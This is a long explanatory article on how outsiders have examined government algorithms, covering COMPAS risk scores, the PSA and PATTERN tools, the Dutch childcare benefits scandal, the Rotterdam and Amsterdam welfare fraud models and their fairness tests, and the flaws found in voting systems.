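### Glenn Rodríguez finds a wrong answer

Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in upstate New York, had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation when the parole board turned him down. An article reproduced in the AI Incident Database attributes the refusal to a high COMPAS score. Rodríguez checked his form and found an error in one of the inputs. The Wisconsin judges thought that being able to check for such errors protected Loomis, but it did not help Rodríguez. He did not know the weights, so he could not show that the error had affected his score, and he went back to the board the following year with the same score.

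Somebody with the software could have entered Rodríguez's form twice, once with each answer, and told him the difference in his score without making the formula public. The prison authorities could have done this if they had the access the company describes. A lawyer could have done it under a duty of confidentiality, but according to the article, companies often refuse to disclose details to defence lawyers even on those terms.

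No one knows how common such errors are, but Rudin and colleagues argue that a complicated questionnaire makes them more likely and harder to spot. If staff got 1% of answers wrong at random, about three in four forms with 137 items would contain a mistake. Most of those items do not affect the risk scores, but up to 26 feed the violence score, and at the same error rate about 23% of forms would have a mistake among those 26. With only nine items, 9% of forms would have one. The researchers also found people with long criminal records who had the lowest possible score, including a man whose history included cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery. They suspect missing or mistyped data, but without the formula they cannot rule out that COMPAS scored those people as designed.

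Typing errors can happen even with a readable formula. In California, someone entered a defendant's criminal history wrongly into a much simpler tool than COMPAS, and the defendant was released before trial and killed a bystander. But if a simple formula is published, anyone with the defendant's record can repeat the sum and catch the mistake.

### Does a useful score need to be complicated?

In January 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with people who had no training in criminal justice. Given seven details about each defendant, these people predicted reoffending correctly 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, Criminal Legal News reported. A statistical model using only age and number of past convictions was about as accurate.

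equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* said that COMPAS uses six inputs to assess risk, not 137. The company also suspected that the researchers had built and tested their two-input model on the same data, which makes a model look better than it is. This is a real danger with large models, but a model with two inputs and thousands of cases has little room to fit chance patterns in the data. The company added that a similar result from another method confirmed that COMPAS worked. Perhaps it did, but a buyer might then ask what the extra questions added. The percentages prove little either way, because on the corrected Broward figures, someone who predicted that nobody would be rearrested would have been right 64% of the time.

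Rudin and her colleagues conclude that the state should use a simple model where it predicts as well as a secret one. Their example, a rule that a computer produced from data, predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 19 or 20, is 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences at any age. They use it to show that a reader can see what such a rule does and object, for instance, to treating a man of 19 differently from a woman of 19. They don't recommend using the rule. A judge can also adjust a readable score sensibly. If the defendant has just finished drug treatment, the judge can weigh that against the points for age and past offences, but can't do so if the points are secret.

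The usual defence of secrecy is that companies won't invest in models they cannot protect. The researchers answer that academics already build recidivism models that work as well, without charging the courts. A harder objection is that more complex methods may eventually do better. R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* cites a simulation in which a machine-learning model cut the jail population by 42% with no rise in crime. But the simulation mainly compared the model with judges' decisions, so it doesn't show that a short list of points would have done worse. The institute wanted governments to require published code, weights and anonymised training data when they buy such tools.

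### What publication exposed

*We need to know the algorithms the government uses to make important decisions* (Diakopoulos, 2016) describes how students at the University of Maryland asked all 50 states in autumn 2015 for documents about the algorithms they used in criminal justice. Only Oregon disclosed the 16 variables and their weights in a model for predicting reoffending. Nine states refused, saying that a company owned the information, and Kentucky cited its contract with a philanthropic foundation.

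The Laura and John Arnold Foundation did make its tool's scoring rules public. Its *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) explains how to score the assessment of that name (PSA), which judges use when deciding whom to release before trial. The document gives the points for each of the PSA's nine factors, which all come from the defendant's age, current charge and record. The PSA rates the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, and it has a flag for violence. The score for missed court dates depends on only four factors, all of which a defendant can check: whether another charge was pending at the time of the arrest, any earlier conviction, missed court dates in the past two years, and older missed court dates.

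The PSA calculation is short enough to do by hand, but Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which now supports the tool, forbids this to avoid human error. Its *PSA Requirements* (2022) tells courts to use software and to print the result for each factor in each defendant's report. Defendants can then see the inputs and work out what each contributes, which addresses both halves of the Rodríguez problem. Idaho made openness a legal requirement for pretrial scores in 2019.

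It is hard to name an error in the PSA's formula that publication revealed. This may be because the formula is sound, or because the important questions about it, such as whether it predicts equally well in Oregon and New Mexico, require court records rather than the formula to answer.

PATTERN, the federal prison system's risk assessment tool, offers more evidence because the First Step Act of 2018 ordered the Justice Department to review, validate and publicly release it every year. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020) records that the department released PATTERN in July 2019, invited comments, and had changed the tool in response by January 2020. A year later, the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) disclosed discrepancies in some of the measures used to build it. Outside consultants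 and Bureau of Prisons researchers corrected them together, and the corrected version, PATTERN 1.3, appeared in the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). Given a randomly chosen reoffender and non-reoffender, PATTERN 1.3 ranks the reoffender as higher risk 75% to 79% of the time.

The published tool contained errors, which the government acknowledged and corrected within about a year. It did so partly because the points were published, but also because the consultants had the bureau's data, which no outside reader had, and a law required the government to report what the reviews found. The corrections mattered a great deal because, according to *The First Step Act Constitutionalizing Prison Release Policies*, PATTERN alone determines who is eligible for early release, with no discretion for prison officials.

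### How agencies check and use the scores now

*Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) describes COMPAS as still in use across hundreds of jurisdictions, with weights that are still proprietary, although in 2020 its owner was trying to make the model public under a patent. The New Mexico jail in the study uses COMPAS to assign prisoners to minimum, medium or maximum security. Jackson and Mendoza, who also wrote the company's reply to Rudin, carried out the jail's previous validation in 2020. Severson's draft report covers 40,170 bookings from 2021 to 2024. Prisoners who broke the jail's rules had a higher security level than those who did not about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This probably understates how well the full score works, because the test compares only three levels, and breaking jail rules is not the same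 as reoffending after release. But Severson needed only the jail's records to test the tool, and any agency that uses COMPAS could commission and publish the same kind of test without breaching the company's secrecy.

Local reviewers test the PSA in a similar way. Multnomah County, which includes Portland, Oregon, explained in a January 2026 validation that the tool shows patterns among groups and does not give the probability that a particular person will miss court. *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* likewise advises courts not to let the score replace judgment in individual cases.

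Officials differ greatly in how closely they follow a score. The Vera Institute of Justice's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* examined 168 transcripts of hearings at which New York's parole board had refused release. In 85% of them, COMPAS had rated the prisoner a low risk for violence and arrest. The sample was not representative, but these prisoners had little to gain from learning the weights, because the board had refused them despite a favourable score. Louisiana, by contrast, now ties eligibility for parole to a score called TIGER. ProPublica reported in 2025 that TIGER relies on factors a prisoner cannot change and does not consider efforts at rehabilitation. A prisoner there who finds a mistake in the score has to get it corrected before the board will consider anything else.

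## What have outsiders found inside welfare fraud models?

In the Netherlands, reporters have tested a model that Rotterdam used to pick welfare recipients for investigation. They ran it on invented people to see what changed their scores, which nobody outside the company behind COMPAS could do with that system. Amsterdam ran similar tests for reporters on its own welfare fraud model. Dutch debate about such models usually starts from the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and the government resigned in early 2021. The tax authority also used a risk model, but officials and a harsh repayment rule caused much of the harm.

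### What the childcare model did

Parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare allowance. From April 2013 to November 2019 the benefits department, then part of the tax authority, scored new claims and changes to claims every month before paying them. A letter to parliament, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), explains the method. Staff supplied past claims that officials had judged correct or incorrect, along with indicators such as income, number of children and the distance between home and the childcare provider. The model learned which indicators went with mistakes and gave each claim a score between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.05. Officials checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for, without knowing the scores or the reasons for them. New claimants sometimes waited months for their money.

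One indicator recorded whether the claimant had Dutch nationality, and a "no" raised the score. The department included it because of the "Bulgarian fraud" case at the time and because staff thought that foreign claimants made more mistakes. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013. After hearing the department's explanation, he accepted that the rules did not discriminate by design but warned that they might do so in effect. The indicator's influence shrank as the model received more correct claims from people without Dutch nationality, but the department did not remove it from the childcare model until October 2018.

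People without Dutch nationality were still over-represented among the 1,000 highest childcare scores in one month of 2019, as were single parents and families with incomes under €20,000. Low earners receive the largest allowances, which explains part of the imbalance, but the ministry accepted that it could not rule out bias. A government analysis in April 2022 found that another indicator, named "age-BSN" after the Dutch citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect.

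Members of parliament had asked for the model itself. The ministry replied that nobody could turn an IT system into readable documents at the press of a button, and sent more than 70 documents about the model instead. In a follow-up letter, also titled *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), the ministry added that it could not say how much any one indicator had affected the scores over time, because the indicators influenced one another. The reporters in Rotterdam later measured such effects in a model whose inputs also interacted, so interaction alone did not make this impossible. But the childcare model also changed as staff gave it new examples, so a full answer would have required a saved copy of every version.

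### How much of the harm came from the model?

The Dutch data protection authority concluded in July 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and two related violations (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). Its findings also covered what people did without the model. The news agency AP (2020) reported that inspectors had used records of claimants' dual nationality when they assessed claims and looked for organised fraud. The model's nationality indicator cannot explain that, because it treated someone with a Dutch and a foreign passport the same as someone with only a Dutch one.

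The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax office €3.7 million for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The office had no legal basis for the list, and much of the information on it was wrong, according to EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that staff also had instructions to treat nationality and appearance as signs of possible fraud.

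A check could ruin a family mainly because of how officials applied the repayment rules. Suppose a mother received a €10,000 allowance and had to pay €1,000 of the childcare bill herself, but could prove only €950 of that payment. Until October 2019, officials would treat the whole claim as invalid and could demand all €10,000 back. In DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, argues that the law did not oblige the tax office to do this and that the courts should not have approved it. If the debt exceeded a certain amount, officials often assumed the parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. They then refused a payment plan based on what the family could afford, which left some families with less than the minimum income.

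The model did not select everyone who went through this. Officials also checked claims for large amounts and investigated the customers of childcare providers they suspected of helping parents cheat. The ministry told parliament in 2021 that these group investigations did not use the model. It later emerged that the model's scores had reached the team that helped launch these investigations, as well as joint projects with other agencies. PwC, a consultancy, found in 2023 that using the scores in joint projects had not directly led officials to cut or stop anyone's allowance.

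The best evidence on the model's part in the scandal comes from *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits department that two outside professors checked. The model selected nearly 93,000 childcare and rent allowance claims for officials to check, and officials reduced or stopped 60% to 70% of them. Of the more than 80,000 people who made those claims, about 5,500 were later officially recognised as victims of the scandal. The study also compared 500 people whose childcare claims the model had selected with 500 whose claims officials had checked because of the amount. The first group included 146 recognised victims and the second included 145, so officials seem to have treated both groups equally harshly.

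This does not rule out a problem with the model, because the study compared people only after they had been selected and did not test whether the model had selected the right ones. The repayment practice determined how much money a family could lose in a check. If the model selected poor single parents for checks more often than other people, it helped determine which families lost that money.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) gives the model a larger role, as part of a system under pressure to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for itself. Lighthouse Reports, the newsroom that investigated both city models, gives the algorithm a "leading role" in the scandal in *The Limits of Ethical AI*, but calls the extent of its role unclear in its *Methodology* for the Rotterdam investigation. The second description fits the evidence better. Publishing the model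 in 2013 would have shown many more people that nationality counted against claimants, but it would not have exposed the repayment practice, which the courts already knew about and had approved.

The state is still compensating families. Officials have finished nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases and are now working through claims for additional damages, according to the government progress report *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* (1848.nl, 2026). One foundation handles about 300 of these claims a month but would need to handle at least 675 for everyone entitled to more money to receive an offer by the end of 2027, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) reports.

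Some affected families also had children taken into care. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) found that the government was not, for now, carrying out its promised review of their files. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm to one victim's children. Three members of parliament have asked the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

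Counts of victims may be too high. People involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). That also weakens the comparison of 146 with 145, which relies on the ministry's decisions about who was a victim.

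### How reporters got hold of Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. Between 2017 and 2021, it ranked them with a model it had built with the consultancy Accenture. The model estimated each person's chance of having broken the rules, deliberately or by mistake. The city referred the top tenth for investigation, and investigators typically checked 1,000 to 1,500 people a year. Some of these people only had to show documents such as bank statements. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

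Lighthouse Reports asked dozens of public bodies for their welfare fraud models, and only Rotterdam provided everything needed to run one. Getting it all took nearly two years. The city first released the code that trained the model, a list of the model's inputs and their importance, performance evaluations and a handbook for the city's data scientists. After further negotiation it handed over the model file, which holds everything the model learned and can score anyone whose details are entered.

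The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web page of charts showing how the values of each input were distributed. The reporters found the individual records used to make the charts in the page's source code. The records contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes. The reporters moved them to secure storage, took legal advice and decided to keep them until publication. Rotterdam said that this "should not have happened" and asked the reporters to delete the data.

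### What the list of inputs could not tell

Rotterdam's model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, past relationships, command of Dutch, and caseworkers' opinions of people, even comments on their appearance. The city had already published the list in 2021. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that anyone who read the list with the history of Dutch welfare policy in mind could have spotted the bias before the model scored anyone. Reading the list is quicker than running tests, and it is enough for someone who objects to the city using a person's looks or language at all.

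The training code contained a script to check whether the top tenth had too many people of one sex, age group, district or relationship status. Nobody could have learned about the script by running the model. Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script.

But the list shows only how much the model relied on each input, not the direction of its effect. On a scale where age has an importance of 100, the number of children has 10.85 and being a woman has 9.90. These figures would be the same if the model favoured women.

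Nor can anyone simply look up the direction in the model file, because the model has no single weight for being a woman. It consists of 500 decision trees, each of which asks up to nine questions about a person. A tiny invented one might read:

- Under 30, with children: add 0.3
- Under 30, without children: add 0.1
- 30 or over: subtract 0.1

In this tree, having children adds 0.2 for someone aged 25 and nothing for someone aged 50. The training program builds each new tree to correct the mistakes of the trees before it. To score someone, the model adds up their results from all 500 trees and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The effect of having children therefore depends on the person's other characteristics, and the practical way to find it is to run the model.

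### Changing one trait at a time

The reporters compared scores in two ways. First, they scored the real records and compared groups, such as women and men. This shows how each group scores but not why, since the women may also differ from the men in age or income. So they also made two copies of the records and listed everyone as a woman in one and as a man in the other, changing nothing else. Any difference between the two sets of scores must come from sex.

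| Trait | Comparing real people | Changing only this trait |
|---|---|---|
| Being a parent | Parents about 1.7 times over-represented in the top tenth | With one child, 1.09 times over-represented |
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Average score almost 0.02 higher |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be in the top tenth | More than 1.5 times as likely |

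Having a child had little effect on the score by itself. Most of the gap between parents and others came from facts that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Being a woman raised the score by more than the gap between men and women showed, because other differences between them hid part of the effect. Age had the largest effect, and changing it alone moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher.

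The effects of these traits also added up. The reporters gave everyone in one copy of the data the characteristics of a migrant mother, and everyone in another those of a single Dutch man. The model placed the migrant mothers in the top tenth of risk scores more than five times as often as the single Dutch men.

This method can create people who could not exist, such as a childless person with two children. To avoid this, the reporters had to change related inputs together, and they found more than 130 dependencies between inputs in the code and the data. Some of their invented people were still unlikely, such as someone over 60 with a small child, and the model's score for such a person means little. As a check, the reporters repeated the tests on artificial records that resembled the real ones and mostly got similar results.

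People who spoke a language other than Dutch were over-represented in the top tenth, but Turkish speakers were under-represented. A reader of the list might have wrongly assumed that the model penalised every migrant group.

The training data revealed a flaw that no one could have found from the model file alone. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, whereas a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. The model therefore had little data on young people, even though it relied on age more than on any other factor.

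### What the reporters could not test without outcomes

In its own evaluation, Rotterdam concluded that its model was 50% better than random selection at identifying people who had broken the rules. When the city checked people at random, it found a violation in about 21% of cases. If that is the right baseline, investigating 100 people chosen by the model would have uncovered about 32 violations, and investigators would have found nothing on the other 68. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at a chart of the model's performance, called it "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh given the 50% improvement, but investigating 100 people at random would still have uncovered about 21 violations, without scoring anyone on their language or relationships.

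The reporters could not tell whether the model was wrong more often about some groups than others. The records Rotterdam accidentally released did not show who had broken the rules, and the city refused to provide this information. Young people may have broken the rules more often, or investigators may have looked harder at them. Some of the training cases came from themed investigations, which might cover all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Separating these explanations would require the results of checks on randomly chosen people.

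Some objections apply regardless of error rates. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. Rotterdam itself concluded that the language inputs were too close a proxy for a migrant background.

By then the model was no longer in use. Rotterdam had changed its inputs four times and suspended it in 2021, after the city's own tests found bias that the city could not remove. Feathers points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that six years passed between the model's introduction and the first full public account of it. The findings came too late to help the people it had ranked. The same findings could have helped improve its successor, but Rotterdam declined to share details of the new model it was developing.

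### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam released its model before using it on anyone. The city wanted the model, called Smart Check, to pick out new welfare applications that deserved a closer look. It hoped to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated and treat groups more fairly than caseworkers did. When the same newsroom asked for the code and documents in early 2023, the city handed them over at once. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* for Amsterdam suggests that the city did so because officials had worked hard to build a fair system and thought they had succeeded.

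Smart Check used 15 inputs on subjects such as housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. None recorded sex or nationality. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each input. A reader can see from the savings curve, for instance, how many points each amount adds. An applicant's score came from adding up the points, and a score above 0.56 meant an investigation.

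The Amsterdam model flagged some groups far more often than others, even though anyone could read it and its inputs look harmless. This happened because ordinary facts about housing or income can correlate with nationality. Reading the inputs closely, as van Schie and colleagues recommend, would have revealed much less in Amsterdam than in Rotterdam.

The city discovered the problem by testing the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and having staff re-examine those it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The counts below are based on the published rates for the original model and rounded to whole people.

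| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| All who did not need investigating | 530 | 403 |
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | 137/530 = 25.86% | 177/403 = 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 137/346 = 39.60% | 177/530 = 33.33% |

Among applicants with nothing wrong in their applications, those who were not Dutch were 70% more likely to be flagged than those who were. But when staff investigated flagged applications, they were more likely to find nothing wrong if the applicant was Dutch. Both results are true because the groups had different shares of people who needed investigating, which is also why ProPublica and the owner of COMPAS disagreed.

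Amsterdam chose to equalise a fourth measure, the number of wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in the group. This was 13.70% for Dutch applicants and 17.68% for the others. The city reasonably wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. But the gap looks smaller on this measure, about 30% compared with 70% for the false positive rate, because the group total includes people who did need investigating. An applicant who had filled in everything correctly would probably care more about the false positive rate.

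These rates do not describe Amsterdam's ordinary applicants. They imply that 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the test needed investigating, whereas caseworkers had been picking out about 7% of people. The city also admitted that deciding who needed investigating was partly subjective. If staff were more likely to see a problem in a non-Dutch applicant's file, they would have counted some mistaken flags as correct, and the true gap would be wider.

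Even perfect figures would not show whether such a gap is lawful. The computer scientist Hilde Weerts examined fairness tests for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. She concluded that they can measure a difference between groups but cannot determine whether there is a good reason for it, as she says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* (2026).

### Why the bias came back reversed

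The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count more than others. Suppose staff had marked 60 of 100 applicants with a non-Western nationality as needing investigation, and 40 of 100 with a Western nationality. The training program could count each of the 60 marked non-Western applicants as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.25 cases, so that both sets add up to about 50. For the Western applicants, it would count each of the 40 marked applicants as 1.25 cases and each of the other 60 as 0.83. Both groups would then appear equally likely to need investigation, and facts that hint at someone's origin would be less useful for the model's predictions.

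Before reweighting, applicants with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. On the test data, reweighting nearly eliminated that difference but widened others. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap grew. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were mistaken also grew.

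In the summer of 2023, the city piloted the reweighted model on all incoming applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations mostly increased, but the chance that one would find something hardly changed. In late November 2023, the city announced it would shelve the pilot.

The model had learned from data in which more than half the applications needed investigating, so a threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants, and raising it would have reduced the number of flags. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Caseworkers had also been more likely to investigate women needlessly, and apparently less likely to do so with non-Dutch applicants, so the pilot's errors were biased in the same directions as theirs, though that could be a coincidence. The model had replaced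 the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare how the two would have handled the same applications.

Finding the reversal required real applications from the summer of 2023 and a record of what staff found in them. It did not show in the code or the curves, which anyone could read, or in the test results, which had looked good enough for the city to go ahead.

The national register's entry for Smart Check, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use but doesn't mention the reversal. The entry was last changed in September 2025, yet it still gives the city's expectations from before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than staff do. The pilot contradicted both. An agency that publishes its test results but never adds what happened afterwards can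 leave the public with a better opinion of a model than the agency has.

### Testing data that never leave the city

European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving reporters the records of people the model had scored. Instead, the reporters wrote tests and sent the code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and sent back only totals. Lighthouse Reports believes no city had done this before.

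The officials returned four counts for each group: people correctly flagged, people wrongly flagged, people correctly left alone, and people the model should have flagged but did not. The groups were defined by sex, age, Dutch or Western citizenship, and parenthood. The counts covered the training, test and pilot data, and the model before and after reweighting. Readers can use these counts to calculate every fairness measure mentioned above, including those the city had decided not to use. The reporters used them to show what reweighting had made worse, and published the totals so that others could repeat the calculations.

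Here the reporters had data on outcomes, which they lacked in Rotterdam, but they had only group totals instead of individual records. Separate totals for women and for parents do not show how the model treated mothers, so the reporters would have had to request separate totals for mothers. In Rotterdam, they could use the individual records to check any new combination they thought of.

The arrangement also required the reporters to trust the city, which could have changed the numbers before sending them. The reporters could not check the numbers against the records, but they saw no sign of tampering, and the results largely matched the city's unpublished internal reports. A more concrete problem was that Amsterdam could not fully reproduce its earlier work. It could not recreate the original split between training and test cases, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from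 those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain, although they led to the same conclusions.

An outside body with legal access to the records, such as a court of audit, could run the same code and compare the totals. The city would still have to save the exact data and model version behind each result, or nobody could tell whether a discrepancy was deliberate. The tax authority, where the childcare model began, could use such tests too. In August 2025 the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, was still urging it in *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025) to draw up a plan for checking whether its automated selection tools meet the legal requirements.

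## Why do elections need more than open code?

Civio learned of BOSCO's errors from people who complained about refusals, and Amsterdam could compare its model's flags with what staff later found. Elections offer neither kind of evidence, because the ballot is secret. No voter can look up how a machine counted their vote, and someone whose vote was counted for the wrong candidate has no reason to suspect it. Voting software mostly applies fixed rules, like the housing office's calculator, so reading its code should reveal a lot, and experts who have read such code have found serious faults. But voters cannot tell from the code what software a machine is running on election day.

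### What California's reviewers found

In 2007 Debra Bowen, California's secretary of state, asked eight makers of voting machines for their source code. Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia supplied it. Of the other five, four did not intend to have systems running in California after 1 January 2008 and one missed the deadline, according to Nextgov's *Studies find coding flaws persist* (2008). Over two months, 42 researchers read the three companies' code and documents and staged attacks on their machines, as Blaze recounts in *California voting systems code review now released*.

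The team that read Diebold's code found design flaws that attackers could use to change the outcome of an election. The Hart team judged that many of the attacks it found would be extremely hard to detect and correct. Rubin (2007), in *California source code study results*, quotes both findings and argues that they are reason to stop using these machines in public elections. Separate "red teams", acting as attackers, compromised all three systems, according to the *Overview of Red Team Reports*.

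The red teams made no allowance for seals, locked rooms or other precautions officials might take. A Sequoia spokeswoman objected in IT World Canada that the tests had not followed the procedures of a real election. Her objection is fair for the staged attacks, since a laboratory has no poll workers watching the machine, but it is weaker for the code reviews. Precautions depend on the officials who carry them out, and a dishonest official could exploit a flaw that is hard to detect.

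Bowen withdrew approval from all three companies' systems and then restored it with conditions, as Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use* reports. According to the digital rights group EFF, one condition required officials to take a voting device out of service if it crashed, manually check every vote cast on it, and reinstall its software from an approved source before using it again.

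California published the researchers' reports but not the code, so controlled access was enough to find these flaws. Getting them repaired was harder, and a year later Nextgov reported that manufacturers were not fixing security flaws aggressively.

### How a Swiss voting system could prove a false count

Four Swiss cantons (regional governments) were already using Swiss Post's online voting system when Swiss Post prepared a new one with the software company Scytl. The new system was supposed to offer universal verifiability, meaning that observers can check mathematically whether it counted the votes it received. Swiss Post released the source code in February 2019. Within weeks, Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, described a flaw that earlier audits had missed.

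The flaw was in the part that shuffles the votes. An online vote arrives encrypted but linked to the voter who sent it. Before anyone decrypts the votes, several servers in turn shuffle them and encrypt them again, so that nobody can link a decrypted vote to a voter. Because the new encryption changes how every vote looks, a dishonest server could replace some votes without anyone noticing. Each server must therefore produce a proof that it took the votes it received and changed only their order and encryption.

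These proofs use commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A server fixes a number at the start without revealing it, and must not be able to change it later. To commit to a number m, the server picks a random number r and publishes

C = gᵐ × hʳ

where g and h are public numbers. Suppose someone knows that h = g⁵. Then C equals g to the power m + 5r. A server that committed to 7 with r = 3 has published g²², because 7 + 15 = 22. It can later claim to have committed to 2 with r = 4, because 2 + 20 is also 22.

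In a real system the secret exponent is hundreds of digits long instead of 5, and nobody can work it out from g and h. But whoever generates g and h can know it from the start, and Swiss Post's system did not rule this out. An authority that kept the exponent, which cryptographers call a trapdoor, could alter votes and still produce a proof that passed every check. Lewis and colleagues demonstrated this with four votes, represented by the numbers 2, 2, 3 and 7. In their published transcript, the shuffle turns these into 2, 3, 3 and 7, and the system's checks accept the proof.

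The Swiss Federal Chancellery, which oversees online voting, stressed in *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) that the flaw did not let anyone break into the system. This was true but not very reassuring, because the proof was meant to catch cheating by people who already had access.

Two weeks later the researchers reported a second flaw. A proof of this kind has to answer a challenge that the prover could not predict. No live examiner sets the challenge, so the system calculates it by scrambling the prover's own claims. Swiss Post's version left some of the claims out of this calculation, so a cheat could choose them after seeing the challenge. Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *How not to prove your election outcome*, showed that a dishonest decryption service could use this to turn valid votes into nonsense and still produce a proof that it had decrypted them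 correctly. Their *Addendum* showed that a voter's infected computer could similarly send a nonsense vote and fake the proof behind the codes that voters use to check their choice.

According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019*, one of the flaws affected the system already in use, and the cantons could not use it for the vote on 19 May. The Chancellery had at first said that this system was safe. Open Privacy's *Reseach into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System* says that officials in New South Wales, Australia, who used related Scytl software, had to install an emergency patch during an election. In June the Swiss government put off making online voting a regular option, and Swiss Post did not offer its system for the federal elections in October.

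In *How not to prove your election outcome*, Haines, Lewis and colleagues later traced the failures to mistakes in implementing cryptographic components. The system could have been unsafe even if the description of its design was correct, so someone had to read the code.

However, Swiss Post required researchers who wanted official access to the code to accept a non-disclosure agreement. Lewis, Pereira and Teague refused and worked from a leaked copy, which according to Open Privacy let them publish without the risk of being silenced. Nobody can know whether Swiss Post would have tried to silence them. It did pay Open Privacy 2,500 francs as a share of a reward for the finding.

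Swiss Post now runs a public bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws. In the three months to 30 September 2025 it received 103 reports, according to Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025). Five concerned the source code, all of low severity, and none concerned the cryptography. Swiss Post rejected 84 and was still reviewing 14. It paid out €4,500 in all. The absence of reported cryptographic flaws is encouraging, but only a few people in the world could find one like the trapdoor, and we can't tell from these figures whether any of them looked. Publication also creates work, since Swiss Post had to review and reject about four in five reports. It can cause small leaks too. One of the five accepted reports was about an access token for an internal tool, which Swiss Post had accidentally left in a published script.

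### Is the machine running the published program?

VotingWorks, a non-profit American maker of voting equipment, puts all of its code online. Its machines scan paper ballots and do not connect to the internet. In September 2026 VotingWorks (2026) announced that its system had met VVSG 2.0, the newest federal standard for voting equipment, making it the first open-source voting system with federal certification. Votebeat's *Can VotingWorks' publicly viewable software code help restore faith in voting machines?* reports that New Hampshire had approved the machines on condition that they obtained this certification by the end of 2026. The federal programme is voluntary, and other states still have to approve and buy the system before their voters will use it.

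Open code has not ended suspicion of ballot counters in New Hampshire. In October 2026, critics told the state's Ballot Law Commission that the machines were a "black box" and had given off questionable radio signals during the September primary. WZID's *Ballot Law Commission weighs concerns over New Hampshire's voting machines* (2026) reports that officials found no evidence for the claims, and that the suppliers VotingWorks and LHS said the machines do not connect to the internet. One campaigner thought everything "would be put to bed" if town officials could look inside the machines.

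There is no sign that the critics are right about the radio signals. *VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Voting System Test Report* (Bickley, 2026) records that the laboratory examined the system to make sure it had no wireless capability. But the critics have noticed a real gap. Although anyone can read VotingWorks's code at home and a laboratory can test a machine in Colorado, a voter in Manchester, New Hampshire, can't confirm that the scanner in front of them contains the same program.

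Software fingerprints narrow this gap. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file gives a completely different number, and with a good method nobody can construct a second file with the same fingerprint. So if the fingerprint of the program on a machine matches the official program's fingerprint, the two programs are identical.

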